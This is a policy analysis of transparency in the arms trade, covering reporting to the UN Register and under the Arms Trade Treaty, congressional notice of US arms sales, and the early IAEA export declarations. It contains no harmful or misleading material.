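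Nearly half of the export lines in Wezeman's study of the 2017 returns had no importer's entry to compare them with. The Register's website now lets anyone compare reported exports with imports, and it shows imports together with domestic purchases where a state has reported both, but these comparisons still depend on states filing returns. Getting returns from a dozen large importers would probably do more to make the comparisons useful than adding any new category of weapon.

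### The 2025 review and the American withdrawal

The latest expert review ended with a report by the Secretary-General in 2025. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/28, in which it "decides to adapt the scope of the Register" in line with the report's recommendations. The clause does not specify any weapons. The Assembly had used almost identical wording after the 2022 review.

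The change was modest. On 18 February 2026, UNODA (2026) asked governments to report their transfers for 2025. The request still refers to seven main categories, with small arms as the "plus one" for states in a position to report them. Figures on holdings and domestic production remain voluntary. The review therefore resolved neither the importers' old objection nor the newer complaint about small arms. UNODA also told governments that it would publish their returns in its online database, a decision it linked to wider UN reforms.

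On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the UN Register. The United States is the world's largest arms exporter. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. Since the UN Register has no members, withdrawal in this case means that the United States stops sending returns.

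The administration gave no reason specific to the Register. El-Sabawi (2026), in *US withdrawal from 66 international organisations reasserts America First policy*, quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement about the whole list, which called the bodies redundant, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty. Paolo Von Schirach of the Global Policy Institute told her he doubted that all of them were very useful. Others she spoke to worried about the signal the withdrawals would send to countries that had long accepted the case for collective action. The decision looks like a break in policy, because an American official had served in the Register's expert group as recently as 2016. A later president could reverse it by submitting a form.

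The first return affected by the order was due on 31 May 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the United States filed it. The total that August, about 72 returns, doesn't show whether it did, because the total changes by several returns each year.

Without a return from the United States, the Register would lose a large part of the trade, although the participation figures would barely change. UNODA's estimate of 90 per cent depends on regular reporting by the largest exporters, and it would no longer hold without American data unless the buyers reported the missing transfers. Most European governments report, so an analyst could recover many deliveries of American aircraft and missiles to Europe from the importers' returns. Few Middle Eastern governments report at all. If the United States stays out, the Register would therefore not record most American sales to the region whose arms purchases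 led to its creation.

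## Annual reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The United States could leave the UN Register so easily because reporting to it is voluntary. The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect on 24 December 2014, makes reporting a legal duty. Its members filed their first annual reports in 2016, covering transfers made in 2015. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett 2025), a study for the Stimson Center, reviews the first decade of these reports. Its figures and the treaty secretariat's give a rough idea of how much reporting the duty has added.

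### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 creates two reporting duties. Under the first, a new member has one year to describe the laws and offices it uses to control arms transfers, and it must report later changes "when appropriate". In *Status of Reporting*, a presentation for the treaty secretariat in late August 2026, Nijs (2026) counted 94 of these initial reports from the 116 states that owed one, and only eight updates. More than half of the reports are over nine years old and may describe export licensing offices that no longer exist.

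The second duty is the yearly report on exports and imports, which covers the Register's seven categories and small arms. A government can send the treaty secretariat a copy of its UN return as long as it includes small arms. Canada, Greece, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did this for 2024.

Article 13(3) also lets governments leave out "commercially sensitive or national security information", and each government decides what that covers. The secretariat's standard form has a box where governments can declare that they have left something out. Without that declaration, readers would assume that a withheld shipment never happened. Stohl and Bramlett found that 15 of the 50 public reports for 2024 declared an omission.

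Several of the omissions concern Ukraine, as Holtom and colleagues had expected. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine altogether. The Netherlands listed F-16 combat aircraft without saying how many, and Australia gave the value of the combat drones it sent but not the number. The form allows governments to report values so that they have an alternative to hiding a transfer completely, and a value gives readers some idea of the transfer's scale.

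### Why licences and deliveries do not add up

Article 13(3) lets states report either licences or deliveries. To see the difference, suppose that in 2025 Ardonia licenses the export of 40 armoured vehicles to Belmark, but its factory falls behind. The licence expires at the end of 2026 with five vehicles unfinished, so Ardonia issues a second licence for those five. Every vehicle reaches Belmark in the same year it leaves Ardonia.

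| Year | Licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40 | 15 |
| 2026 | 0 | 20 |
| 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 40 |

The licences total 45 vehicles because the second licence covers five of them again. If Ardonia reports licences for 2025 and switches to deliveries from 2026, its reports total 65 vehicles.

Comparisons between the two countries' reports are also misleading if Ardonia reports licences and Belmark reports arrivals. For 2025, Ardonia would report 40 vehicles and Belmark 15, so 25 would seem to be missing. The following year, Ardonia would report none and Belmark 20. Both governments would have reported accurately, and an investigator who treated these differences as signs of diversion would waste time on them.

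Some annual reports count deliveries, some count licences, and some mix the two. According to Stohl and Bramlett, 22 states publicly reported exports of heavy weapons for 2024. Twelve of them gave deliveries, four gave licences, three used both and three did not say. Adding Italy's licensed exports to Spain's deliveries therefore produces a total that measures neither licences nor deliveries. Germany reports deliveries of heavy weapons but licences for small arms, and warns that its licences set maximum quantities and can run for more than a year. The British report stated that its data included both licences and deliveries, but did not identify which figures were which.

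The treaty allows states to report licences or deliveries, but it could still require them to label each figure as one or the other. Belgium marked each of its heavy-weapon entries as a licence or a delivery, and Denmark split its armoured vehicles into licensed and delivered quantities, so readers can tell them apart. *After the First Annual Reports to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2016), published by the German research institute BICC, called for a compulsory standard form. The form is still optional, although 40 of the 50 governments that reported publicly for 2024 used the current version.

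### Ten years of filing

Nijs counted 70 reports for 2025 from the 115 states that owed one, or 61 per cent. For 2015 the figure is 87 per cent, and the years between show a fairly steady decline. The last column below gives the share that had filed by the first yearly conference after the deadline, which is usually in August:

| Year of transfers | Reports due | Filed by August 2026 | Share | Share at first conference |
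|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 53 | 87% | 72% |
| 2016 | 75 | 59 | 79% | 63% |
| 2017 | 89 | 67 | 75% | 54% |
| 2018 | 92 | 72 | 78% | 60% |
| 2019 | 97 | 75 | 77% | not given |
| 2020 | 105 | 79 | 75% | 54% |
| 2021 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 57% |
| 2022 | 110 | 80 | 73% | 58% |
| 2023 | 112 | 81 | 72% | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 78 | 69% | 64% |
| 2025 | 115 | 70 | 61% | 61% |

Late filing accounts for much of the apparent decline. The reporting rate for 2024 was 64 per cent in August 2025, 68 per cent when Nijs counted again in March 2026, and 69 per cent that August. By then, reports for 2015 had had ten years to arrive, and those for 2025 less than three months. The number of governments that had filed by the same stage fell only from 72 for 2024 to 70 for 2025. The last column shows no downward trend after 2017, and its two most recent figures are the highest since 2016.

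New members account for most of the rest. Many of the states that joined later had no established system for controlling arms transfers, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), written for the members' yearly conference. To isolate the effect, the treaty secretariat looked only at the 61 states that had owed a report for 2015. By March 2026, 83 per cent of them had filed a report for 2024, close to the 87 per cent that had filed for 2015. That leaves about 26 reports from the other 52 states, a rate of about half.

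So the founding members report almost as consistently as they used to. The treaty has still gained very little from its recent growth in membership, because the number of annual reports has stayed at around 80 since 2020 while the number due has kept rising.

Only 41 per cent of the reports due for 2025 arrived on time, even though the secretariat allows a week's grace.

### Comparing the duty with the request

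The UN Register's voluntary returns provide a rough control. Stohl and Bramlett compared reports on 2024 transfers that had reached the two systems by 5 October 2025:

| | Filed with the treaty | Filed with the Register |
|---|---|---|
| 57 treaty members | Yes | Yes |
| 15 treaty members | Yes | No |
| 5 treaty members | No | Yes |
| 6 other UN members | Outside the treaty | Yes |

Seventy-two treaty members submitted the report the treaty requires, and 62 answered the request to report to the UN Register. The difference of ten seems small given that only the treaty report is a legal obligation. It also includes Palestine, which belongs to the treaty but can't report to the Register because it isn't a full UN member.

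The gap probably understates the effect of the duty to report, because some treaty reports are now reused as Register returns. Since 2021 the treaty's standard form has included a box that lets the UN do this. The treaty secretariat sends these reports to UNODA in batches, and the government has nothing more to do. The secretariat passed on 31 reports for 2021 and 41 for each year from 2023 to 2025. In Wezeman's figures for 2017, before the box existed, a third of the governments that had reported under the treaty did not report to the Register. For 2024 the share was about a fifth. Some of the 62 Register returns therefore exist because the treaty had already made a government collect the data.

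About 80 UN members have not joined the treaty, yet only six returns came from outside it, which suggests that a request alone achieves little. As with the 2017 figures, though, the treaty's members were probably more willing to report to begin with.

It is harder to explain why Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname answered the request but did not meet the duty. Lebanon and San Marino had never submitted an annual report under the treaty. One possible reason is that a Register return can leave out small arms. The duty seems to bring in some reports that a request would not, and it makes small arms a standard item rather than an optional one. But it falls far short of producing a report from every state required to submit one.

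### Reports that only governments can read

Many members meet their reporting duty with restricted reports. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) found that 7 per cent of the reports for 2015 were restricted, compared with 34 per cent for 2020. The share then levelled off at around 30 per cent, and Nijs found the same share for 2025.

Fifteen states have only ever filed restricted reports. At least seven switched from regular public reporting to restricted reporting, and at least three switched from restricted to public. Another 17 have alternated between the two with no clear pattern. Finland published its exports for 2023 but restricted its imports, then published everything for 2024. Given how many states have changed, the choice may often depend on who fills in the form that year. The Stimson Center lists a change of personnel as one possible cause.

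Nineteen states have filed a restricted treaty report and a public UN Register report for the same year. Ten did so for 2024, according to Stohl and Bramlett. Slovakia and Cyprus both restricted their treaty reports. Slovakia publicly reported its exports and imports of heavy weapons and small arms to the UN, and Cyprus filed a public nil report. Some governments had ticked the box on the restricted form that lets the UN reuse the data.

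Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some of these governments want to keep their small-arms exports secret. That could be true of China, which published its heavy-weapon exports through the Register but has filed only restricted reports under the treaty. That explanation doesn't fit Lithuania, which also published its small-arms exports and imports. A restricted report could contain details that the public one lacks, but outsiders can't check.

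When the Stimson Center and SIPRI asked governments why they restricted their reports, some cited security, sensitive information or obligations under other agreements, and others had done it by mistake. Restricting a report keeps it from Russia and Belarus, which are outside the treaty, and that might appeal to Latvia and Lithuania. It can't be their only reason, though, because both published returns through the Register for 2024.

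### Why reports are missing

The Stimson Center's *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025) groups the obstacles to reporting into four kinds: officials who do not know about or understand the duty to report, a shortage of staff and money, bureaucratic problems, and political or security concerns. It treats the lack of resources as the root of many of the others. By October 2025, 23 members had never filed an annual report. The UN classes 17 of them as least developed countries, small island developing states or both, which fits the paper's emphasis on resources.

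Even a government with working records can struggle to compile a report. At a meeting of treaty members in March 2026, Paraguay said it was difficult to combine data from different institutions and reconcile customs records with administrative ones. Still, a small or poor state can complete the report if someone is assigned to do it. Nine of the 50 governments that filed their 2024 reports on time were in the same UN groups, including Sierra Leone and Palau.

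By 5 October 2025, France had not filed its report for 2024, and neither had Austria, Estonia or Hungary. A lack of resources can't explain France's failure to file. At the March meeting, French officials described their government's annual report to parliament on arms transfers, which even covers refusals. France presumably had most of the figures and treated the treaty form as a low priority. It is also one of seven "regional champions" that are supposed to encourage other members to report.

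Of the remedies the secretariat and the members have tried, software has probably helped the least. The share of reports filed through the secretariat's online tool fell from 18 per cent for 2018 to 8 per cent for 2025. The secretariat surveyed governments to find out why, but only 20 had replied by March. They cited a lack of awareness or training and said they preferred a document they could edit offline. The ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting says that an online platform for exchanging information has never served its purpose.

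Direct help looks more promising. A SIPRI project with Cameroon produced a public manual for preparing the reports. It is unclear whether the project has worked, since Cameroon had not submitted a report for 2024 as of October 2025. Persistent reminders may also help. Between March and August 2026, the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles submitted 11 overdue reports in total, and the Central African Republic and Togo filed for the first time. Nobody has shown that outreach caused these filings.

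Ideas for further remedies are scarce. When the chair of the March meeting invited new initiatives, no delegation proposed one. Members are now preparing a five-year strategy for the treaty, due by 2027, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*. One suggestion, recorded by Wilton Park, is to present reporting as a way for governments to improve their own data and coordination. That might persuade a ministry that thinks reporting only benefits other countries, but it would not give the ministry more staff.

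### What the public reports contain

The ATT Monitor, an independent project that reviews the reports every year, applies five tests to decide whether a report is "meaningfully transparent". The report must be public, break transfers down by type of weapon, name the trading partners, distinguish licences from deliveries, and give either the number of items or their value. Alexandra Marksteiner, one of the project's researchers, explained these tests in the United Nations' recording *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026).

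These are modest standards. The invented entry for Ardonia's 40 vehicles would pass if it also stated whether the vehicles were licensed or delivered. But of the 113 states that owed a report for 2024, only 77 had filed one by the Monitor's cut-off date. About 53 of those reports were public, and 26 of the public ones, about half, passed every test. This means that 23 per cent of the states that owed a report passed, the lowest share the Monitor has recorded, down from almost half for 2015.

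Restricted reports fail automatically and are far more common than in 2015, so the decline does not prove that the public reports have become vaguer. The record on detail is mixed. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026), a statement delivered for the Monitor, noted that more states specified weapon types and separated licences from deliveries for 2024 than for 2023.

Some entries are too vague to be of much use. Iceland gives only the number of items, with no trading partner. Botswana reported that its imports came from "various" states, and Norway recorded several exports of heavy weapons to "multiple states". A neighbour can't tell from such an entry whether the weapons went to an ally or a rival. Marksteiner singled out Peru's report as the most consistently detailed. It gave the number and value of each import, along with the supplier, the country of origin and the make or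 model. It also named the final users or the companies that bought the weapons. Peru's report suggests that a middle-income country can complete the form in detail without too much difficulty.

According to Marksteiner, public reports for 2024 recorded about 500,000 exported heavy weapons but only 30,000 imported ones. For small arms, the figures were 1.8 million and about 600,000. She attributed the gap to the many large importers outside the treaty. Some of it must also come from exporters that count licences, but the reports do not show how much.

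### What follows from having no penalty

A member loses very little by ignoring Article 13. The Bahamas and Guyana had owed annual reports since 2016 but didn't file one until 2025. Grenada, Guinea, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had each missed ten reports by October 2025. The secretariat lists which governments have filed, which may embarrass those that haven't, but it doesn't seem to bother those that have failed to report for years.

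No one settles disputes about what the reporting duty covers. In *Arms Trade*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the British minister Duncan (2019) argued that the treaty encourages states to record imports but does not oblige them to, so they have no duty to report them. This is hard to reconcile with Article 13(3), under which members "shall" report imports as well as exports. The United Kingdom reported no imports for 2015 to 2021. It added imports of heavy weapons for 2022 and small arms for 2024, although no one had ruled that its earlier reading was wrong.

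The Stimson Center's *ATT Annual Reports in Review* (2018) points out that the treaty has no specific verification mechanism. No one officially checks the content of the reports, so even a careless report counts as compliance.

Would a penalty help? It might move governments such as France's, which have the data and file late. It would do less for a ministry that can't find its own records, and the cheapest way to avoid punishment would be a vague or restricted report. It could also put off states that are thinking of joining, and the treaty already lacks some of the most important ones. The table combines the positions of the five largest exporters with SIPRI's estimates of their share of the world trade, as relayed in Al Defaiya's *SIPRI* (2026):

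| Exporter | Share of exports, 2021–25 | Treaty report for 2024, as of 5 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | Outside the treaty |
| France | 9.8% | Not filed |
| Russia | 6.8% | Outside the treaty |
| Germany | 5.7% | Public |
| China | 5.6% | Restricted |

The two exporters outside the treaty account for nearly half of the trade. Israel and Turkey have not joined either, although both reported to the Register for 2024. Nine months after the end of that year, Germany was the only one of the five largest exporters with a publicly available treaty report for 2024.

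Importers' reports can fill part of this gap, as they can in the Register, but only if they name the supplier. For 2024, Costa Rica, Guyana, Iceland, Mexico and Panama named no supplier for any of their imports, and Sweden kept the suppliers of its heavy weapons classified.

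## Notice to the US Congress before arms sales

The United States has stayed outside the Arms Trade Treaty and ordered its agencies out of the UN Register, but it announces its large arms sales before it makes them. Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the president to notify Congress of a large sale and then wait, so that Congress has time to pass a law blocking it. The system dates from 1974, when rapid growth in American arms sales worried many legislators. It is the model for a recent bill on AI chip exports. A country that fears its neighbour's purchases can learn of an American sale before anyone signs the contract, instead of months after delivery.

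### What triggers a notice

American weapons go abroad by two main routes. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells to another government. In a direct commercial sale, an American company sells under a State Department licence. Section 36 covers both, with thresholds that depend on the goods and the buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026), a guide for members of Congress updated in March 2026, gives the following figures:

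| | Most countries | NATO members, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Major defence equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other arms and services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Firearms (commercial sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 15 days |

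"Major defence equipment" means weapons that were especially expensive to develop or produce. A sale requires notice if it meets any one of the thresholds. The Congressional Record, the published proceedings of Congress, contains a notice of a sale to Greece worth about $80.1 million. This is below the $100 million threshold for arms in general, so the sale presumably included at least $25 million of major defence equipment.

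If the government upgrades a weapon after the first notice but before delivery, it must explain the upgrade to the committees at least 45 days before the weapon leaves. The leaders of either committee can also ask for 30 days' warning of a shipment. The U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*, which contains the text of section 36, separately requires a report to Congress within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

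### From private warning to signed offer

Suppose that the US government wants to sell Belmark 40 armoured vehicles for $80 million, and that Belmark is not one of the favoured allies. If nobody objects, the sale goes through these steps:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The State Department tells the House and Senate foreign affairs committees in confidence |
| 20 to 40 | The government sends Congress the formal notice |
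| 50 to 70 | The government may issue its letter of offer, which Belmark can then sign |

The Defense Department promised the confidential step in a letter of February 1976, and it does not appear in the Act. Since 2012 the State Department has run it as a "tiered review", whose length depends on the weapon and the buyer. Committee members can ask questions or place a "hold" on the sale. The State Department's inspector general, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, wrote in 2020 that the department generally sends no formal notice while a hold is in place. However, a hold has no legal force, so the department may still proceed.

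The formal notice for a government sale then appears in the Congressional Record. A March 2026 entry on radios for Belgium gives a policy justification and lists the equipment and support, the military department in charge, earlier related sales and any commission paid to middlemen. An annex describes how sensitive the technology is. If an annex is classified, senators can read it in the committee's office, according to the Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026). In the Greek case, the State Department also promised a news release.

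Commercial sales receive less publicity. The Act requires the government to print notices of these sales in the Federal Register, which it does in batches after sending them to Congress. The State Department (2026) published one batch of 49 letters in February. Congress is notified on time, but an outsider who relies on the Federal Register may learn of a sale too late to object.

A notice describes a proposed sale, so it is even further from delivery than a licence. In 2016 the US government proposed to sell Pakistan eight F-16 fighters, which Pakistan never bought. Adding up the notices therefore overstates American exports.

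The waiting period keeps running when Congress is in recess. In the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on a resolution against a sale. If it does nothing, any senator who supports the resolution can move to discharge it, which means taking it from the committee so that the full Senate can consider it. For government sales to the favoured allies, this can happen after five days. A single senator can therefore force a vote on an arms sale. The House has no equivalent procedure, so a single representative can't force a vote if the majority on the Foreign Affairs Committee leaves a resolution alone.

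### Why a simple majority is no longer enough

Under the 1974 law, Congress could stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court undermined this power in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, which did not concern weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that the Court barred one chamber of Congress from vetoing an executive decision, because a measure must go to the president for signature or veto before it can have legal force. A concurrent resolution also bypasses the president, even though both chambers pass it.

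In February 1986, Congress changed the Act so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The president is likely to veto it, having just proposed the sale. Before the change, opponents needed only a majority in each chamber, or 51 senators and 218 representatives if everyone voted. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto.

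The change mattered within three months. On 8 April 1986 President Ronald Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate passed a resolution blocking the sale by 73 votes to 22, and the House passed it by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May but told the Senate majority leader the same day that he would drop the Stingers. On 5 June, 66 senators voted to override the veto and 34 to sustain it. The override fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed, so the sale of the Sidewinders and Harpoons went ahead.

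Under the 1974 rule, the House and Senate votes in May would have ended the whole sale. But the same majorities might not have formed under that rule. Some members may find it easier to vote against a sale when they expect a veto, because they can register their disapproval without being held responsible for ending the deal.

### Fifty years of votes

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counts 298 attempts from 1974 to December 2024, 171 by concurrent resolution and 127 by joint resolution. The total exaggerates the number of serious challenges, because senators introduced 61 of the concurrent resolutions on one day in September 1976. Only three of the 171 concurrent resolutions got out of committee.

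The cases that went furthest nearly all concerned Arab buyers:

| Year | Proposed sale | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and other equipment for Saudi Arabia | House objected, 301 to 111; Senate did not, 48 to 52 |
| 1985 | Arms for Jordan | Resolution became law; Reagan postponed the sale |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Both chambers objected; veto survived by one vote |
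| 2019 | 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan | Senate opposed all 22, House three; Trump vetoed the three |

The Jordan resolution is the only one that became law, and all it achieved was a delay until at least early 1986.

In 2019 opponents won majorities in both chambers but came less close to blocking a sale than in 1986. The Senate passed 22 resolutions on 20 June, and the House passed only three of them, on 17 July. These three covered guided bombs and related work, including a plan to make bomb components in Saudi Arabia. President Donald Trump vetoed all three a week later, and the Senate failed to override him.

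The recent votes have mostly been about Israel. They are motions to discharge a resolution blocking a sale from committee, so a majority would only have brought the resolution before the full Senate. Bernard, in *Nearly all Senate Democrats vote to block Israel arms sales*, reports that 15 senators supported such a motion in April 2025. That July, 27 opposed a sale of small arms for the Israeli police and 24 opposed a sale of bombs. On 15 April 2026, 40 opposed a sale of bulldozers and 36 opposed a sale of bombs. Senator Chris Murphy also forced votes in June 2025 on sales to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which he presented as a stand against corruption in foreign policy (Congressional Record (2025)), but the votes did not stop the sales.

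Support for the Israel motions more than doubled in a year, but every supporter caucused with the Democrats. The 40 supporters were 11 short of a majority and 27 short of the number needed to override a veto. According to Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the backers expect to lose but hope the debate will push Israel and the US government to do more to protect civilians. Their hope reflects the familiar claim that publicity makes sales politically harder. The votes show that opposition has grown within one party, but the administration has continued to propose sales.

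### When the president declares an emergency

The president can skip the waiting period by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. Congress still receives the notice, with a detailed justification, and the notice still provides a prompt public record. But Congress loses the chance to object before the government makes its offer.

Administrations of both parties have used this emergency power. Secretary of State Michael Pompeo used it in May 2019 for the 22 transfers that the Senate later opposed. Secretary of State Antony Blinken used it for Ukraine in 2022 and 2024 and twice for Israel in December 2023. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it for Israel in February 2025 and again on 6 March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war with Iran. On 19 March the State Department sent Congress at least six more emergency notices, four for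 the United Arab Emirates and the others for Jordan and Kuwait. Legis1, a congressional news service, says a May update of the Congressional Research Service report added more sales to Israel, the Emirates and Kuwait, and the first to Qatar.

No one outside the executive has to agree that an emergency is real, and some of these emergencies are easier to accept than others. Ukraine was under attack when it received ammunition and rocket launchers, and Gulf states had good reason to want air-defence missiles in March 2026. It is harder to see why a 2019 plan to make bomb components in Saudi Arabia could not wait 30 days, since setting up a new production line takes far longer.

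The bulldozers and bombs in the April 2026 votes appear to come from sales for which Rubio had declared emergencies in February 2025 and March 2026. If so, the bulldozer vote came more than 13 months after the notice. Congress can still pass a law blocking a sale at any time before delivery, but the buyer may have signed a contract by then, and breaking it could cost the US government money and damage its relations with the buyer.

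### Sales that changed without a law

The case for the notice system therefore depends on sales that administrations delayed, reduced or abandoned to avoid a dispute with Congress. The Congressional Research Service says congressional opposition has affected the timing and composition of some sales and "may have dissuaded" presidents from proposing others. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

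The evidence that congressional objections change arms sales is strongest for disputes fought in public. In 1986 Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a sale to Saudi Arabia on the day he vetoed the resolution blocking it, when he needed to win back senators who had voted against him. In 1981 he made written promises about the sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia before the Senate narrowly let it through. Congress later required him to certify that the promised conditions had been met before the planes were delivered. In both cases the sale was already public, and the concessions clearly followed the objections.

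Pakistan's F-16s are a weaker case. An attempt to force a vote against the sale failed in March 2016. Members of Congress also objected to paying for the aircraft with American military aid, so the US government told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan let the offer expire in May. Congress clearly affected the outcome, but mainly through its control over aid, which it would have had without section 36.

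Evidence about the confidential review is much scarcer, because the review is meant to keep objections out of public view. In 2017 a senior State Department official, Tina Kaidanow, told a House subcommittee that confidentiality protects relations with the buyer. No public list of holds exists, so we can't calculate how many sales changed. The inspector general's account carries some weight because that office can inspect the department's files. It describes a general practice of waiting when a member objects, but it doesn't show how many of those sales would have gone ahead unchanged anyway.

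The 2019 emergency offers a rare look at the queue. Pompeo ordered his department to complete the formal notification of "22 pending arms transfers", so these sales had not yet reached the formal stage. Holds probably account for many of the delays, given how strongly Congress opposed arming Saudi Arabia at the time. The emergency also shows how quickly a secretary of state can clear the queue.

The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* calls informal holds one of Congress's few practical instruments and criticises the second Trump administration for disregarding the review. A hold works as long as officials want the committees' goodwill, for example on budgets and appointments. The restricted notice to a few legislators thus seems to influence sales more than any other part of the system, while the public notice usually comes after the administration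 has committed itself.

Transparency International U.S.'s *New House Bill Would Increase Risks of U.S. Arms Sales* goes further and credits the notices with helping to keep American weapons from criminal groups and to limit repression. That may be true of particular sales, but researchers would need the history of held sales, including those that went ahead after the hold ended, to test it as a general claim.

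### Splitting sales and raising the thresholds

A government can try to avoid a notice by dividing a sale. Suppose Belmark wants to buy $24 million of major defence equipment. One contract would require a notice, but two contracts of $12 million would not. The *Foreign Military Sales Reform Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would raise the thresholds and make it an offence for federal employees to structure sales this way. According to PolicySoup's page on the bill, it would also order an inspector general's report on the practice. A June 2026 copy of the page still showed the bill in committee.

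The bill shows that its sponsor suspects splitting, but it doesn't show how often splitting happens. Two small contracts can also be innocent, since armies often order ammunition in batches as money becomes available. An investigator would look for an unusual number of sales just below $14 million, or for repeat orders from one buyer within a few months. The advance notices can't help with this because a successfully split sale never appears in them. The quarterly reports to Congress are a better place to start, since they list offers of major equipment of $1 million or more.

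Exporters complain instead that the review takes too long and covers too many sales. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American arms makers, asked Congress in 2023 to tie the thresholds to inflation. A task force of the House Foreign Affairs Committee noted in 2024 that Congress had not adjusted them since 2003. That February the committee approved a bill to raise the main threshold from $14 million to $23 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Approves Threshold Increases for Arms Sales Notifications* (2024). The bill did not become law.

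A new version, H.R. 3613, would set that threshold at $30 million (Congress.wiki, *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025*). Its sponsor, Ryan Zinke, cited geopolitical changes as well as inflation. The committee approved it 27 to 23, on party lines, on 22 July 2025 (Shetty 2025, *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*). PolicySoup's *Streamlining Foreign Military Sales Act of 2025* showed no further vote as of June 2026. Another bill, H.R. 3998, would raise the firearms threshold from $1 million to $4 million (PolicySoup, *H.R. 3998 (119th) Bill Overview*). That would match the level at which the Commerce Department, which licenses some firearms exports, must notify Congress about semi-automatic weapons.

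The exporters' argument about inflation is stronger than they have made it. The year 2003 is roughly right for the favoured allies, whose separate thresholds were introduced by a law for that fiscal year, but the $14 million and $50 million thresholds for other countries date from 1981. Consumer prices are now about three and a half times as high as they were then, so $14 million in 1981 is worth about $50 million today, well above the figure in H.R. 3613. Transparency International U.S. objects that some of the bill's increases go far beyond inflation. One of the largest would raise the threshold for a yearly forecast of likely sales from $7 million to $30 million. Whether this is excessive depends on the year from which inflation is measured.

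The complaint about delay is less convincing. Without a hold, the confidential and formal reviews together take between 35 and 70 days, while a buyer of fighter aircraft may wait years for delivery. The serious delays come from holds, and the task force itself blamed slow reviews of a "small number" of government sales. Higher thresholds would not release a disputed $300 million sale from a hold. They would spare officials some work on smaller sales, according to *H.R. 3613, as ordered reported by the House Committee on Foreign Affairs* (2025), an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office. A time limit on holds would address the exporters' complaint more directly and keep the smaller sales in the public record.

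## Declarations of nuclear and chemical transfers

Governments report their nuclear and chemical trade to two international bodies, and the public sees almost none of what they report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Both can send inspectors, unlike the offices that run the UN Register and the Arms Trade Treaty. Most of this reporting is now legally required.

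### What Iraq bought before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections. Inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 war, inspectors with much wider powers found that the secret programme had relied heavily on imports.

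Some of the imports were made for nuclear use. Goodman and Stern (2023) explain in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* that others were what nuclear officials call dual-use, meaning they had both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. A flow-forming machine, for example, presses metal into thin tubes, which can become rocket casings or the rotors of gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. The centrifuge itself is not dual-use in this sense, even though it can make either fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, because both of those uses are nuclear.

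Suppliers had to tell the IAEA very little about nuclear sales. States without nuclear weapons reported their imports and exports of nuclear material. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had promised in 1974 to report any nuclear material they exported to these states, and France and China followed in 1984 and 1991. The agency could therefore compare exporters' reports with importers' reports, which its staff call transit matching. Exporters of equipment needed an assurance that the buyer would accept safeguards, but they did not have to inform the agency, so the IAEA could know that a country had bought uranium without knowing that it had also bought machines to enrich it.

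The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states with common export rules, responded to the Iraqi findings with a control list of dual-use items. Licensing officials use the list to decide which sales to examine, but it does not require them to report those sales to the IAEA. The kind of purchases that had caused much of the alarm therefore stayed outside the reporting system.

### A voluntary scheme becomes a duty

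In February 1992 the IAEA's secretariat proposed that states should have to report their nuclear exports and that the agency should verify the reports. By June the secretariat had dropped verification from the proposal. The agency's Board of Governors still refused to endorse a universal duty to report, but many of its members were willing to do so voluntarily, and the Board approved a voluntary scheme in February 1993.

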